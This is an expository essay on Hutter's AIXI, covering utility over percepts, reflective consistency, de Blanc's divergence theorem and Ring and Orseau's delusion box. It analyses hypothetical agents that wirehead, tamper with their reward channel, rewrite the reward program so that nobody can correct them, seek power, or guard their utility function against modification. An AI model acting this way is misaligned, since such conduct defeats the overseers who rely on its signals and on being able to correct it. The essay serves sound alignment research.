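# AIXI's perception-determined utility function and reflective consistency

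## What is AIXI, and what is reflective consistency?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It combines sequential decision theory, which picks the best action for an agent that knows the probabilities, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which supplies probabilities to an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings. Nobody can run AIXI on a real computer, but researchers use it as a standard for what a perfectly rational learner would do and as a model precise enough to prove theorems about.

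AIXI maximises reward, a number it receives through the same channel as everything else it observes. This raises the questions of whether AIXI or a similar agent would tamper with the channel, and whether it would have any reason to rewrite its own program if it could. An agent is reflectively consistent if it has no reason to rewrite its own program.

### The cycle of action and percept

In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept. The percept is everything the agent receives in that cycle, and it consists of an observation and a reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a robot whose actions are limb movements and whose observations are camera images. The reward is a real number and can be zero in most cycles. A chess player, for example, might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 in every other cycle.

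The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, and it is the agent's only information about its environment. Nobody tells the agent the rules of chess or what a camera is, so it has to work these out from the percepts.

The sets of possible actions and percepts are both finite. Since the reward is part of the percept, it has a maximum and a minimum, as Heinisch points out in *Universal agents and utility functions*. So there is always a percept with the highest possible reward.

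### The action rule

Hutter writes the whole agent in one line, but it is easier to read in two. The first gives a weight $w$ to any sequence of percepts, and the second uses those weights to pick the action in cycle $k$:

$$w(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k}\; \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots\; \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big]\, w(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

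The symbols mean the following:

- $a_k$ is the action in the present cycle, and "arg max" picks whichever action makes the expression to its right largest.
- $e_k$ is the percept in cycle $k$, and $r_k$ is the reward it contains. Each sum over $e_k$, $e_{k+1}$ and so on runs through every percept the agent could receive in that cycle.
- $a_{1:m}$ and $e_{1:m}$ are the actions and the percepts from cycle 1 to cycle $m$.
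- $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life, so the square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end.
- $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $U$ is a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the first sum admits a program only if, when $U$ runs it on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, it outputs exactly the percepts in question.
- $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight.

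The first line is the universal prior. It sums over every program that could have generated the percepts and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more. The rule needs no separate learning step, because past percepts are fixed and any program that would have produced different ones drops out of the sum. Noisy environments need no special treatment either, since each is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

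The second line represents planning. Maximisations and sums alternate because the agent will see each percept before it chooses its next action. A chess program searches its game tree in a similar way, but it assumes the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program, whereas AIXI takes a weighted average over the environment's possible responses.

### A worked example

Suppose only two programs fit the history so far, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each weight by the total, 5/32, gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The agent can take action L or action R.

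| Program | Weight | Probability | Reward for L | Reward for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit | 1/8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5-bit | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

If only the next reward counts, L is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and R is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so the agent takes L.

Now suppose the agent receives a reward of 0. This rules out the 3-bit program, which would have given a reward of 1, so the 5-bit program now has probability 1. L now has a value of 0 and R has a value of 1. One percept has reversed the agent's choice by changing its beliefs, while its standard of success has stayed the same.

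With two cycles to go, the same numbers illustrate the purpose of the alternation. If the agent had to fix both actions in advance, its best choice would be L twice, worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. But it can start with L and switch to R if the first reward is 0. That plan is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (0 + 1) = 1.8, which is 0.2 more because the agent can react to the first reward.

The example also shows how much program length matters. If the longer program had been 4 bits instead of 5, the probabilities would have been 2/3 and 1/3, and L and R would have tied with an expected next reward of 2/3. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, and Hutter allows any reasonable one. Evidence from a long enough history can outweigh these differences in length, but early on they can determine what the agent does.

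### Policy, value function and horizon

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. "Start with L, switch to R after a reward of 0" is a fragment of one. To compare policies we need a value function, the expected utility of following a policy from a given history onwards. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, define it in two steps:

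$$V^{\pi}(h) = Q^{\pi}(h\,\pi(h)), \qquad Q^{\pi}(h\,a) = \mathbb{E}_{e}\big[\,u(hae) + \gamma\,V^{\pi}(hae)\,\big]$$

Here $h$ is the history, $\pi$ the policy, $a$ an action and $e$ the percept that follows it. $\mathbb{E}_e$ is the average over possible percepts, weighted by the agent's beliefs. The utility function $u$ scores the history from 0 to 1 after each cycle. The value of an action is its immediate utility plus $\gamma$ times the value of continuing from there, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest value from every history. Setting $u$ equal to the latest reward gives a reward-maximiser like AIXI.

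The horizon sets how far ahead the agent counts utility and how much weight each cycle gets. In Hutter's one-line formula, every cycle up to $m$ counts fully and later cycles don't count. With a discount factor, the weights shrink with each cycle instead. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the most utility an agent can collect over an endless life is 10, and all the cycles from the 45th onwards can contribute at most about 0.1 to that total.

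Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, allow any set of weights with a finite total, and they give a small example in which the later cycles determine which action is better. The agent can take action 1 or action 2, and the environment gives a reward equal to the number of the action. But each time the agent takes action 2, there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The weights on successive cycles are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always taking action 2 doubles each reward received, but the chance that the interaction is still going halves every cycle, so it is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. An agent that looked only one cycle ahead would value the two actions equally, since a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of a reward of 2 have the same expectation.

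The horizon is therefore as much a part of what the agent wants as the utility function is. If the horizon moves as the agent ages, the agent can judge the same plan differently at different times.

### Two idealisations

AIXI is uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate its actions exactly. The universal prior ranges over all programs, and there is no general method for telling which of them will ever produce the next output and which will run forever. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls this the model's major drawback. His 2012 overview describes the actions more precisely as limit-computable, which means that a program could keep revising its guess and eventually settle on the right one, but could never signal that it had settled. According to Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, exact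 AIXI may be harder than limit-computable if we require the best action rather than one close to it.

The theorems concern the ideal agent, but approximations exist. Hutter describes one, MC-AIXI-CTW, that learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

The other idealisation matters more for questions about self-modification. The formula places the agent outside its environment. Each candidate program $q$ takes actions as input and outputs percepts, and no action in the formula can change the rule that chooses the next one. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures*, Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and repeat a common comparison with someone who plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons, and doesn't suspect that the game is running him too. A physical machine, by contrast, is an embedded agent.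 It is part of the environment it acts on, and some of its actions could damage or reprogram it. So to ask whether AIXI would modify itself, we first have to add self-modification to the model, and the answer may depend on how we add it.

### Three kinds of consistency

An agent is reflectively consistent if, by its own standards, it has no reason to replace its decision rule when given the chance.

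Goal preservation is a weaker condition. It requires only that any successor the agent chooses still serves the agent's present utility function, even if the successor makes decisions quite differently. A successor is either the agent that acts after a self-modification or a new agent that the old one builds.

Dynamic consistency is about plans: the plan an agent makes now is the one its later self will want to carry out.

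An agent can have some of these properties and lack others. Take a shopkeeper who cares only about her takings over the year. She judges each theft separately, and lets petty thieves go because chasing someone over a chocolate bar would cost her an hour's trade. She plans this on Sunday, and on Wednesday, with a thief halfway down the street, she still thinks it is right, so she is dynamically consistent. But the local thieves steal from her because they know how she decides. If she could make herself chase every thief whatever the cost, and everybody knew it, the stealing would stop and her takings would go up. By her own standards she has a reason to replace her decision rule, so she is not reflectively consistent. Goal preservation still holds, because the new rule would bring in more money, which is what she wants now.

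The shopkeeper would be dynamically inconsistent if she resolved every evening to open at six but preferred every morning to open at nine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses problems of this kind, which arise when choices are spread out over time, and lists self-destructive addiction among the behaviours they help explain. If the shopkeeper foresees that her preference will change, she has a reason to bind herself the night before. A foreseen failure of dynamic consistency is therefore also a failure of reflective consistency, but the example of the thieves shows that reflective consistency can fail even when dynamic consistency holds.

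Reflective stability is a related but stronger condition. An agent is reflectively stable in a given respect if it will only build successors that think as it does in that respect. The entry *Reflective stability* illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent content with any option whose expected utility clears a threshold. A satisficer will approve of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building a maximiser if it expects the maximiser to clear the threshold.

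### Omohundro's argument

Most later work on goal preservation starts from an argument in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An agent that considers changing its utility function judges the change by its current utility function. A successor with different goals would pursue those goals for its entire future, and would therefore score worse under the current function. So almost any sufficiently capable agent will try to protect its utility function from modification.

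*Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives an everyday example of reflective consistency. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed and can see what he would do after taking it.

Omohundro allowed exceptions to this. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the published transcript of his talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) described a utility function that rewards the agent for having a different utility function stored inside it, and one so large that deleting the unused parts would save valuable memory. He thought both were unlikely in practice. He was more interested in a case he credited to Carl Shulman, in which an agent adds a desire for retribution to its utility function and lets its rivals see the change in order to deter them. Like the shopkeeper who becomes a thief-chaser, this agent changes its utility function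 because doing so serves the old one.

A commenter on Heinisch's essay illustrates the argument with a numerical game. An agent makes two moves, sending A or B each time. Its current utility function assigns 10 to AA, −1 to AB, 0 to BA and 1 to BB, so without interference it sends A twice and gets 10. But between the two moves, a program will change the utility of AA to −1 and of AB to 10. If the agent opens with A, its later self will send B, and the result is worth −1 by the original function. If it foresees the edit, it does best to open with B. Its later self then sends B as well, and the agent gets 1. The edit reduces the agent's result by 9, so it should be willing to give up as much as 9 units of utility to prevent the edit.

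This works only if the agent meets two conditions. It must foresee what its edited self will do, since otherwise it opens with A and never notices the problem. It must also score the outcome by its current utility function. The edited function gives AB a value of 10, the same as AA had before, so an agent that scored its future by that function would have no reason to object to the edit. Everitt and colleagues reach the same two conditions in general form, finding that Omohundro's drive is effective only in an agent that anticipates the consequences of self-modification and judges the future by its current utility function.

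## What does it mean for utility to depend only on perceptions?

AIXI's utility is a sum of rewards, which is a narrow kind of utility function. We can let utility depend on more of the history, and the agent can then have preferences that no sum of rewards would give it. In order of generality, utility can be:

- a sum of rewards, so that one number in each percept counts and each cycle counts separately;
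- any function of the sequence of percepts, so that observations count too, and so do patterns across several cycles;
- any function of the actions and percepts together, so that what the agent did can matter even if it made no difference to what the agent saw.

The term "perception determined" comes from *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), which assigns a utility to every infinite sequence of percepts. A utility function that depends on both actions and percepts is called history-based.

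Some utility functions of percepts cannot be written as a sum of rewards for each cycle. Suppose an agent lives for two cycles, each percept is 0 or 1, and the agent wants the two percepts to match, so 00 and 11 have utility 1 while 01 and 10 have utility 0. If each cycle were scored separately, the utilities of 00 and 11 would have the same total as those of 01 and 10, because each pair of sequences uses every score once. But the actual totals are 2 and 0. To express this preference through rewards, a designer would need something outside the agent to compare the percepts and send the result as a reward.

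Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define a general agent whose utility function $u(h)$ gives every history a number from 0 to 1. They get different agents by changing $u$ and the horizon:

- The reinforcement-learning agent has $u(h) = r_{|h|}$, the last reward received. Adding this up over the cycles gives the total reward, so AIXI is a special case.
- The goal-seeking agent has a utility of 1 in the cycle in which its observations meet some goal, and 0 in every other cycle. It can reach the goal only once, and each cycle of delay halves the value.
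- The knowledge-seeking agent has $u(h) = -\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the programs that still fit the history. It gains utility by ruling programs out. Its utility depends on actions as well as observations, because a program fits only if it would have produced these observations in response to these actions.

The extra generality has drawbacks. Heinisch points out that a designer has to write down a utility function in advance, whereas someone can hand out rewards as events unfold. History-based utility functions are also so flexible that every policy is optimal for at least one of them. For any policy, however foolish, we can set utility to 1 after each cycle in which the agent took the action the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. An agent with this utility function will follow the policy exactly. So we can infer nothing about an agent's behaviour from the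 claim that it maximises some history-based utility function until we know which function.

### Equal percepts, equal value

If two environments, $\mu$ and $\nu$, give the same percept probabilities after every sequence of actions, then every policy has the same value in both, whatever else differs between them.

To prove this, write $\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ for the probability that $\mu$ produces the percepts $e_{1:t}$ when the agent takes the actions $a_{1:t}$. Under a policy $\pi$, a history can occur only if $\pi$ picks every action in it, and its probability is then $\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$. By assumption $\nu$ gives the same number, so under $\pi$ every history is equally likely in both environments. The value of the policy is

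$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \sum_{t} \gamma_t \sum_{h_t} u(h_t)\,\mu^{\pi}(h_t)$$

where $h_t$ runs through the histories of $t$ cycles, $\mu^{\pi}(h_t)$ is the probability of each under $\pi$, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight that the horizon gives to cycle $t$. The utility $u(h_t)$ depends only on the actions and percepts in the history, so replacing $\mu$ with $\nu$ changes nothing in the formula. The proof doesn't mention rewards, so it covers all three kinds of utility function.

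A gardening robot gets a reward of 1 whenever its camera image shows a green garden. The image is green with probability 0.9 if the robot waters and 0.3 if it doesn't. In one environment, the camera points at a garden. In the other, there is no garden, and the camera points at a screen on which a computer draws images with the same probabilities. In both environments, the robot's expected reward over ten cycles is 9 if it always waters and 3 if it never does. If moving from the screen to the garden reduced its reward by 0.01, the robot would refuse, since 8.99 is less than 9. It would also leave the garden for the screen to gain 0.01.

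The robot can't find out which environment it is in, either. Every percept has the same probability in both environments, so if the robot initially assigns the garden twice the probability of the screen, it always will. This requires the percept probabilities to match after every sequence of actions. If the robot could turn its camera and see the edge of the screen, the probabilities would differ after that action, and policies that include it might have different values in the two environments.

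In de Blanc's formalism, the garden and the screen are the same hypothesis, because he defines an environment as a function from actions to percepts and the two functions are identical. AIXI's universal prior includes them as different programs with the same output, but its utility function doesn't take the program as input. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, proposes one that does, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines utility over the agent's model of its environment.

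De Blanc says that defining his utility function over perceptions is perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in his paper. He compares it to assuming that a person cares about her perception of her family and friends, not about the people themselves.

A traveller learns how her family is doing only from letters. If her utility depended only on her percepts, she would prefer receiving cheerful forged letters while her family was in trouble to receiving no letters while they were well. A history-based utility function helps a little, because it also covers her actions and so could penalise her for ordering the forgeries herself. But if a friend arranged them without her knowledge, her history would be the same as if the letters were genuine. Mennen similarly points out that a utility function could penalise actions that look like tampering with the input channel, but the agent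 would exploit any form of tampering that wasn't penalised.

A commenter on Heinisch's essay replies that a machine has only sensory data to go on, so it is hard to see how it could tell real utility from apparent utility. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who has to write the utility function, but it doesn't show that an agent can value only percepts. The traveller can want her family to be well even though letters are her only evidence about them.

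### Three ways for values to depend on inputs

"AIXI's utility depends on its percepts" is easily confused with "AIXI's values depend on its percepts", which has at least three meanings. Suppose a café robot reads the message "This customer would rather have tea".

Under *scoring*, the utility function is fixed and takes the inputs as its argument. The robot maximises its customer ratings. The message raises the rating the robot expects for tea, so it makes tea. Its goal of getting high ratings stays the same.

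Under *inference*, the agent works out its utility function from its inputs. The robot isn't sure whether to count cups of coffee or cups of tea, so it gives each utility function a probability of 0.5. If the message is nine times as likely when the tea function is correct, that function's probability rises to 0.9, and so does the expected utility of a cup of tea. *Value Learners and Wireheading* describes an agent of this type, which Dewey proposed in 2011. The agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and rules for updating it based on its history.

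Under *overwriting*, something replaces the stored utility function. The robot has a file containing a utility function that counts cups of coffee, and the message exploits a bug to change "coffee" to "tea". The robot has learnt nothing about what it ought to want, and every cup of tea it makes from now on is worth 0 under the original function.

All three robots make tea, so one choice isn't enough to tell them apart. But only inference and overwriting change the agent's values. As evidence comes in, inference changes the utility function that guides the agent's choices, but the starting probabilities and the rules for revising them stay fixed. Overwriting may remove those rules as well.

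AIXI as Hutter defines it only does scoring, although the way it learns what earns rewards can look like inference. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as treating all computable reward functions as hypotheses and updating their probabilities as observations come in. These hypotheses are about which actions the environment will reward. Similarly, a person who discovers that a shop pays more for apples than for pears has learnt something about the shop, and she wants money as much as she did before. An agent that corrupts its own inputs is also scoring, because it changes the argument of its utility function but not the function itself.

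If the agent runs on a physical machine, the memory that holds its utility function can be overwritten. Heinisch lists three ways this could happen: by accident, by programmers who want to correct a mistake, or by the agent itself because it wants a function that is easier to satisfy. In her model, the agent can see its current utility function on a screen, so the function is part of the percept. The agent can then work out which utility function it would have at each point in any possible future, but this doesn't determine which of those functions it should use now to compare the futures. Everitt and colleagues note that if the agent uses its present function, a change of utility function matters only through its effect on what later versions of the agent do.

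### When utility has no upper limit

AIXI's rewards have a maximum, but a utility function over percepts need not have one. De Blanc proved that, under two main assumptions, the lack of a maximum can make expected utility useless for choosing between policies.

The first condition is that the agent must give every computable environment a probability above zero, and these probabilities must have a computable lower bound $\rho$. This means that a program can take the description of any computable environment and return a positive number no greater than the probability the agent gives that environment. De Blanc's example is a bound of $2^{-i}$ for the $i$-th program in a list.

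The second is that utility is "computably unbounded from above". A program must be able to read the beginning of some percept sequences and compute a minimum utility that holds for every continuation, and these minimums must have no upper bound. The utility function itself doesn't have to be computable, but any computable function without an upper bound qualifies.

For example, let every percept be 0 or 1, and let utility be the number of 1s before the first 0, with a utility of 0 if no 0 ever comes. A sequence that starts 1110 has a utility of 3, and a sequence with more 1s before the first 0 has a higher utility. So utility can be unbounded even when the set of percepts is finite. Heinisch's agent also has finitely many percepts, but it avoids the problem because it looks only a finite number of cycles ahead and so has finitely many futures to compare.

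De Blanc shows that, under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is computably unbounded both above and below, expected utility is always undefined. In both cases the agent cannot rank its policies.

Expected utility can grow without limit if the utility that environments offer grows at least as fast as their probability shrinks. If environments with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on offered utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on, each would add 1 to the expected utility, and the total would have no limit. If they offered only 1, 2, 3 and so on, the total would be 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2. De Blanc has to show that an agent with a universal prior always faces a sum with no limit.

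He does this with a function that outgrows every computable one. Let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs outputs when its input is 0, leaving out programs that never stop. No program can calculate $B$, and for any computable function $f$, $B(n)$ is greater than $f(n)$ for infinitely many $n$. The proof then has three steps:

1. For each $n$, take the program that outputs $B(n)$ and build an environment around it. The environment runs the program, searches for a percept sequence that fits everything the agent has seen so far and guarantees a utility of at least $B(n)$, and then gives the agent that sequence whatever it does.
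2. Use $\rho$ to limit how improbable these environments can be. Because $\rho$ is computable, 1 divided by the environment's probability is never more than some computable function of $n$.
3. Compare the two. $B(n)$ exceeds that computable function infinitely often, and each time it does, the environment's utility multiplied by its probability is at least 1.

Infinitely many terms of at least 1 can't add up to a finite number. Past experience doesn't change this, because the environments all fit the history so far, and a clever policy doesn't change it either, because the environments ignore the agent's actions.

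The theorem extends de Blanc's earlier result, in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. A forum post, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, disputed that result. Commenters in the thread *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?* discussed whether the critic could choose which hypotheses to include. The 2009 version requires the agent to assign nonzero probability to every computable environment, so a counterexample with a hand-picked set doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

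De Blanc lists four ways out:

- Use a utility function that isn't perception-determined. The theorem then doesn't apply, but he warns that a similar argument might work for other kinds of utility function.
- Use an uncomputable utility function. His example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence, the length of the shortest program that produces it, which has no upper limit but which he says has a finite expectation.
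- Consider fewer environments.
- Use a bounded utility function, which he thinks may be the simplest approach and which guarantees convergence.

In the Kolmogorov example, whether the expected utility is finite depends on the prior. With weights of $2^{-i}$ it is finite, because the complexity of what the $i$-th program produces grows only about as fast as the logarithm of $i$. AIXI's weights fall off much more slowly along such a list. Under them, percept sequences with a complexity of about $k$ bits can have a combined weight of roughly $1/k^2$, so they add roughly $1/k$ to the expected utility. The sum of these contributions, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, has no finite limit.

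Heinisch suggests instead allowing utilities to be infinite or infinitesimal, so that an agent could still compare two infinite amounts. She doesn't prove that this would restore a ranking of policies. AIXI's utility is bounded, since its total reward over a finite lifetime, or with suitable discounting, can't exceed a fixed amount.

### What happens to the missing probability?

In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter define a version of AIXI that can pursue a wide class of history-based utility functions. Mennen, Hibbard and Orseau had suggested particular alternatives to reward, but Wyeth and Hutter believe they are the first to treat a general class rigorously. They want users to be able to specify the utility function, partly because earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne suggests that a reward-maximiser would seek power to its creators' detriment, whatever rewards it was given.

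They require the utility function to be continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of the history determines its value to any precision we choose. Without this condition there may be no best policy. Suppose the agent gets a single reward of $1 - 1/t$, where $t$ is the first cycle in which it takes action 1. It should take action 1 at some point, but waiting one more cycle always gives a larger reward. Mennen gives nearly the same example and notes that an agent that followed his formula would wait forever and end up with 0. Continuity also avoids de Blanc's problem, because with finitely many actions and percepts a continuous utility function is always bounded.

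Another difficulty is that some programs in the universal prior run forever without producing another percept. No algorithm can exclude them all, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. For example, the only two possible percepts might have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, leaving 0.2 missing. The usual formula for rewards adds nothing for the missing probability, but with a general utility function, we have to decide how to interpret it.

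One reading is that the agent has a 0.2 chance of dying here, which would end the interaction. The agent then needs a utility for histories that stop. If A has utility 1, B has utility 0.4 and death has utility 0, the expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62.

The other reading is total ignorance, in which something will happen next but the agent has no idea how to divide the 0.2 between A and B. The expected utility could be anywhere from 0.70, if the whole 0.2 goes to B, to 0.82, if it all goes to A. Wyeth and Hutter calculate the value with the Choquet integral, a generalised average that works when probabilities don't add up to 1. Here it gives the worst case, 0.70. The death reading gives the same value if death is worth 0.4. Wyeth and Hutter show that, for non-negative utilities, the integral always equals an ordinary expectation in which a history that stops has the utility of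 its worst possible continuation.

For discounted rewards that are never negative and can be 0, the two readings agree because the worst continuation, a reward of 0 forever, adds as little as death does. When 0 isn't a possible reward, the readings can favor opposite actions. In the earlier example, action 2 gives twice the reward of action 1 but may end the interaction. Under the death reading, always taking action 1 has a value of 1 and always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3. Under the ignorance reading, the missing probability is assigned the worst possible continuation, which is a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle. This adds another 2/3 to the value of always taking action 2, raising it to 4/3, above that of action 1. Assuming the worst makes the agent more willing to take the risk here because death isn't among the outcomes it considers.

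Under the death reading, an agent whose rewards are all below 0 has a reason to seek death, because it counts death as 0 from then on. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter on this suicidal behaviour. The ignorance reading also has a technical advantage, because if a program can approximate the utility function from below, a program can approximate the value function from below too. This generally fails under the death reading when rewards can be negative.

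There is no decisive argument for either reading. In the post *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth doubts that anyone has justified the death reading well enough, and the paper concedes that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Wyeth also describes the paper as an early version without complete proofs and warns that a safe and useful utility function won't be easy to write down. Under either reading, the utility functions still depend only on the history, and two environments that give all percepts the same probabilities also have the same amount of missing probability. The gardening robot would therefore still be indifferent between the garden and the screen.

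## What does such an agent do when it can control its own inputs?

If the gardening robot could decide what the screen showed, it would go from being indifferent between the screen and the garden to preferring the screen. A screen that always showed a green garden would earn a reward of 1 in every cycle, while watering a real garden earns 0.9 on average.

Ring and Orseau study this situation with a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its percepts before it receives them. The box represents shortcuts that a capable machine might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and would then stop doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

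### How the box works

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, where the garden would be, and the box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. They also divide each action in two. A cycle then has three steps:

1. The agent outputs $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$. Here $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action, such as watering, and $d_t$ is a program for the box to run.
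2. The inner environment receives $a^e_t$ and produces a percept $o^e_t$.
3. The box runs the program on that percept, and the agent receives the result, $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$.

At the start, the program leaves every percept as it is. The robot could replace it with one that sets the reward to 1 and keeps the image. If the garden is brown and the reward is 0, the robot then receives an image of a brown garden and a reward of 1. The inner environment can't read the program, and nothing can alter the agent's own code. (The paper treats agents with alterable code separately.)

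Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", with proofs only where they could give them. The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts, but they assume that it has already found the delusion box and has explored enough for $P(DB)$, the probability it assigns to the box's existence, to be as high as each argument needs.

### When does a reward-seeker use it?

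The reward-seeking agent's rewards range from 0 to 1. Let $\bar r$ be the reward it expects per cycle if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Its two options have the following values per cycle:

- Using the box is worth at least $P(DB) \cdot 1$. If the box exists, the agent gets 1, and if it doesn't, the agent gets at least 0.
- Not using the box is worth at most $P(DB)\,\bar r + (1 - P(DB)) \cdot 1$, because no environment can pay more than 1.

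The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when the first value exceeds the second:

$$P(DB) > 1 - P(DB)\,(1 - \bar r) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

This bound is cautious because it assumes that, in a world without a box, an agent that doesn't look for one would get the full reward of 1. If leaving the box alone instead earns $\bar r$ whether or not there is a box, the agent uses it once $P(DB)$ exceeds $\bar r$.

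| Expected reward without the box | Ring and Orseau's bound | Bound if the agent earns the same in a world with no box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.9 |

When rewards are high, the agent has less to gain from the box, so it needs more certainty before using it. But unless $\bar r$ is 1, it doesn't need to be completely certain.

### Goals, predictions and knowledge

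The value of the goal-seeking agent's goal halves with each cycle of delay. Suppose the goal is to see a message that it has won a game of chess. Winning would take 10 more cycles, but the box could produce the message in 3. Playing on is worth at most $2^{-10}$, and using the box is worth at least $P(DB) \cdot 2^{-3}$. The agent therefore uses the box once $P(DB)$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1%. If winning also took only 3 cycles, the threshold would be 1, and the agent would have no reason, on this argument, to use the box.

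The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next percept, and 0 otherwise. It predicts using a universal prior. Each mistake rules out at least half the weight of the environments that still fit, so learning to predict an environment of prior weight $\rho(q)$ takes about $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ mistakes. Suppose the true environment has weight $2^{-100}$, and all the environments with a delusion box have combined weight $2^{-10}$. The agent might make 100 mistakes before it could predict the true environment, but only about 10 before it was convinced the box existed. It could program the box to output only zeros and then predict zeros forever itself.

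By contrast, the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave its percepts alone, because it gains by ruling out environments. If it tells the box to output zeros, every environment with a box will give it zeros, and it can't rule any of them out. With the numbers above, using the box can't reduce the remaining weight below $2^{-10}$, but observing the inner environment could bring it down towards $2^{-100}$.

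This last result is weaker than the other three. Ring and Orseau's argument covers only an optimal agent that already knows the true environment, though they expect the learning agent to behave similarly. They also claim only that the agent won't use the box "consistently", which allows occasional use.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it is the only one of the four agents they study that behaves as designed. But it is not designed to keep a garden green or win games, so anyone who wanted those things would still need a way to make the agent pursue them.

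The agents that do use the box give up different amounts of information. The reward-seeker only has to overwrite the reward, so it can still receive accurate images of its surroundings. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to overwrite their observations, which blinds them to the outside world. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use. They think the blinded agents resemble drug users more closely than the reward-seeker does, because the reward-seeker can still reason and take in information.

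Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares the delusion box with a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats push a bar that sent current to the reward centre of their brains. He considers the comparison exact for the reward-seeker, since in both cases an action directly increases the reward signal. The comparison is looser for the other agents, which have no reward signal, but Hibbard still thinks the box is a natural way to extend the idea of wireheading to them. His remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of its environment.

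### Can rewards give an agent our goals?

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, reaches a similar conclusion without a delusion box. He argues that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. If we reward such an agent for doing what we want, it has a reason to do it as long as that is the best way to get reward. If it finds a better way, it may work against us. His alternative is the agent mentioned earlier, which infers its utility function.

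One possible reply is that a device outside the agent could turn any utility function of percepts into rewards. But the device would be part of the agent's surroundings, so the agent might be able to tamper with it or its output. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers agents rewarded by a program of this kind. In one hypothetical case, the agent is supposed to learn whether to gather rocks or diamonds, but finds that it can get more reward by rewriting the reward program and preventing anyone from correcting it.

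If the agent rewrites the program that issues its rewards, its utility function doesn't change and is still the total reward it receives. The program is only a source of rewards, as a chess judge would be.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, call this behaviour wireheading, by which they mean subverting the incoming reward or evidence, and treat self-modification as a separate problem. Their example is a chess player that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, because it knows no better way to get the reward. A sufficiently intelligent one will realise it can modify its sensors to report the maximum reward all the time. The two agents can have the same utility function, so the first agent's honest play doesn't tell us what a more capable version would do.

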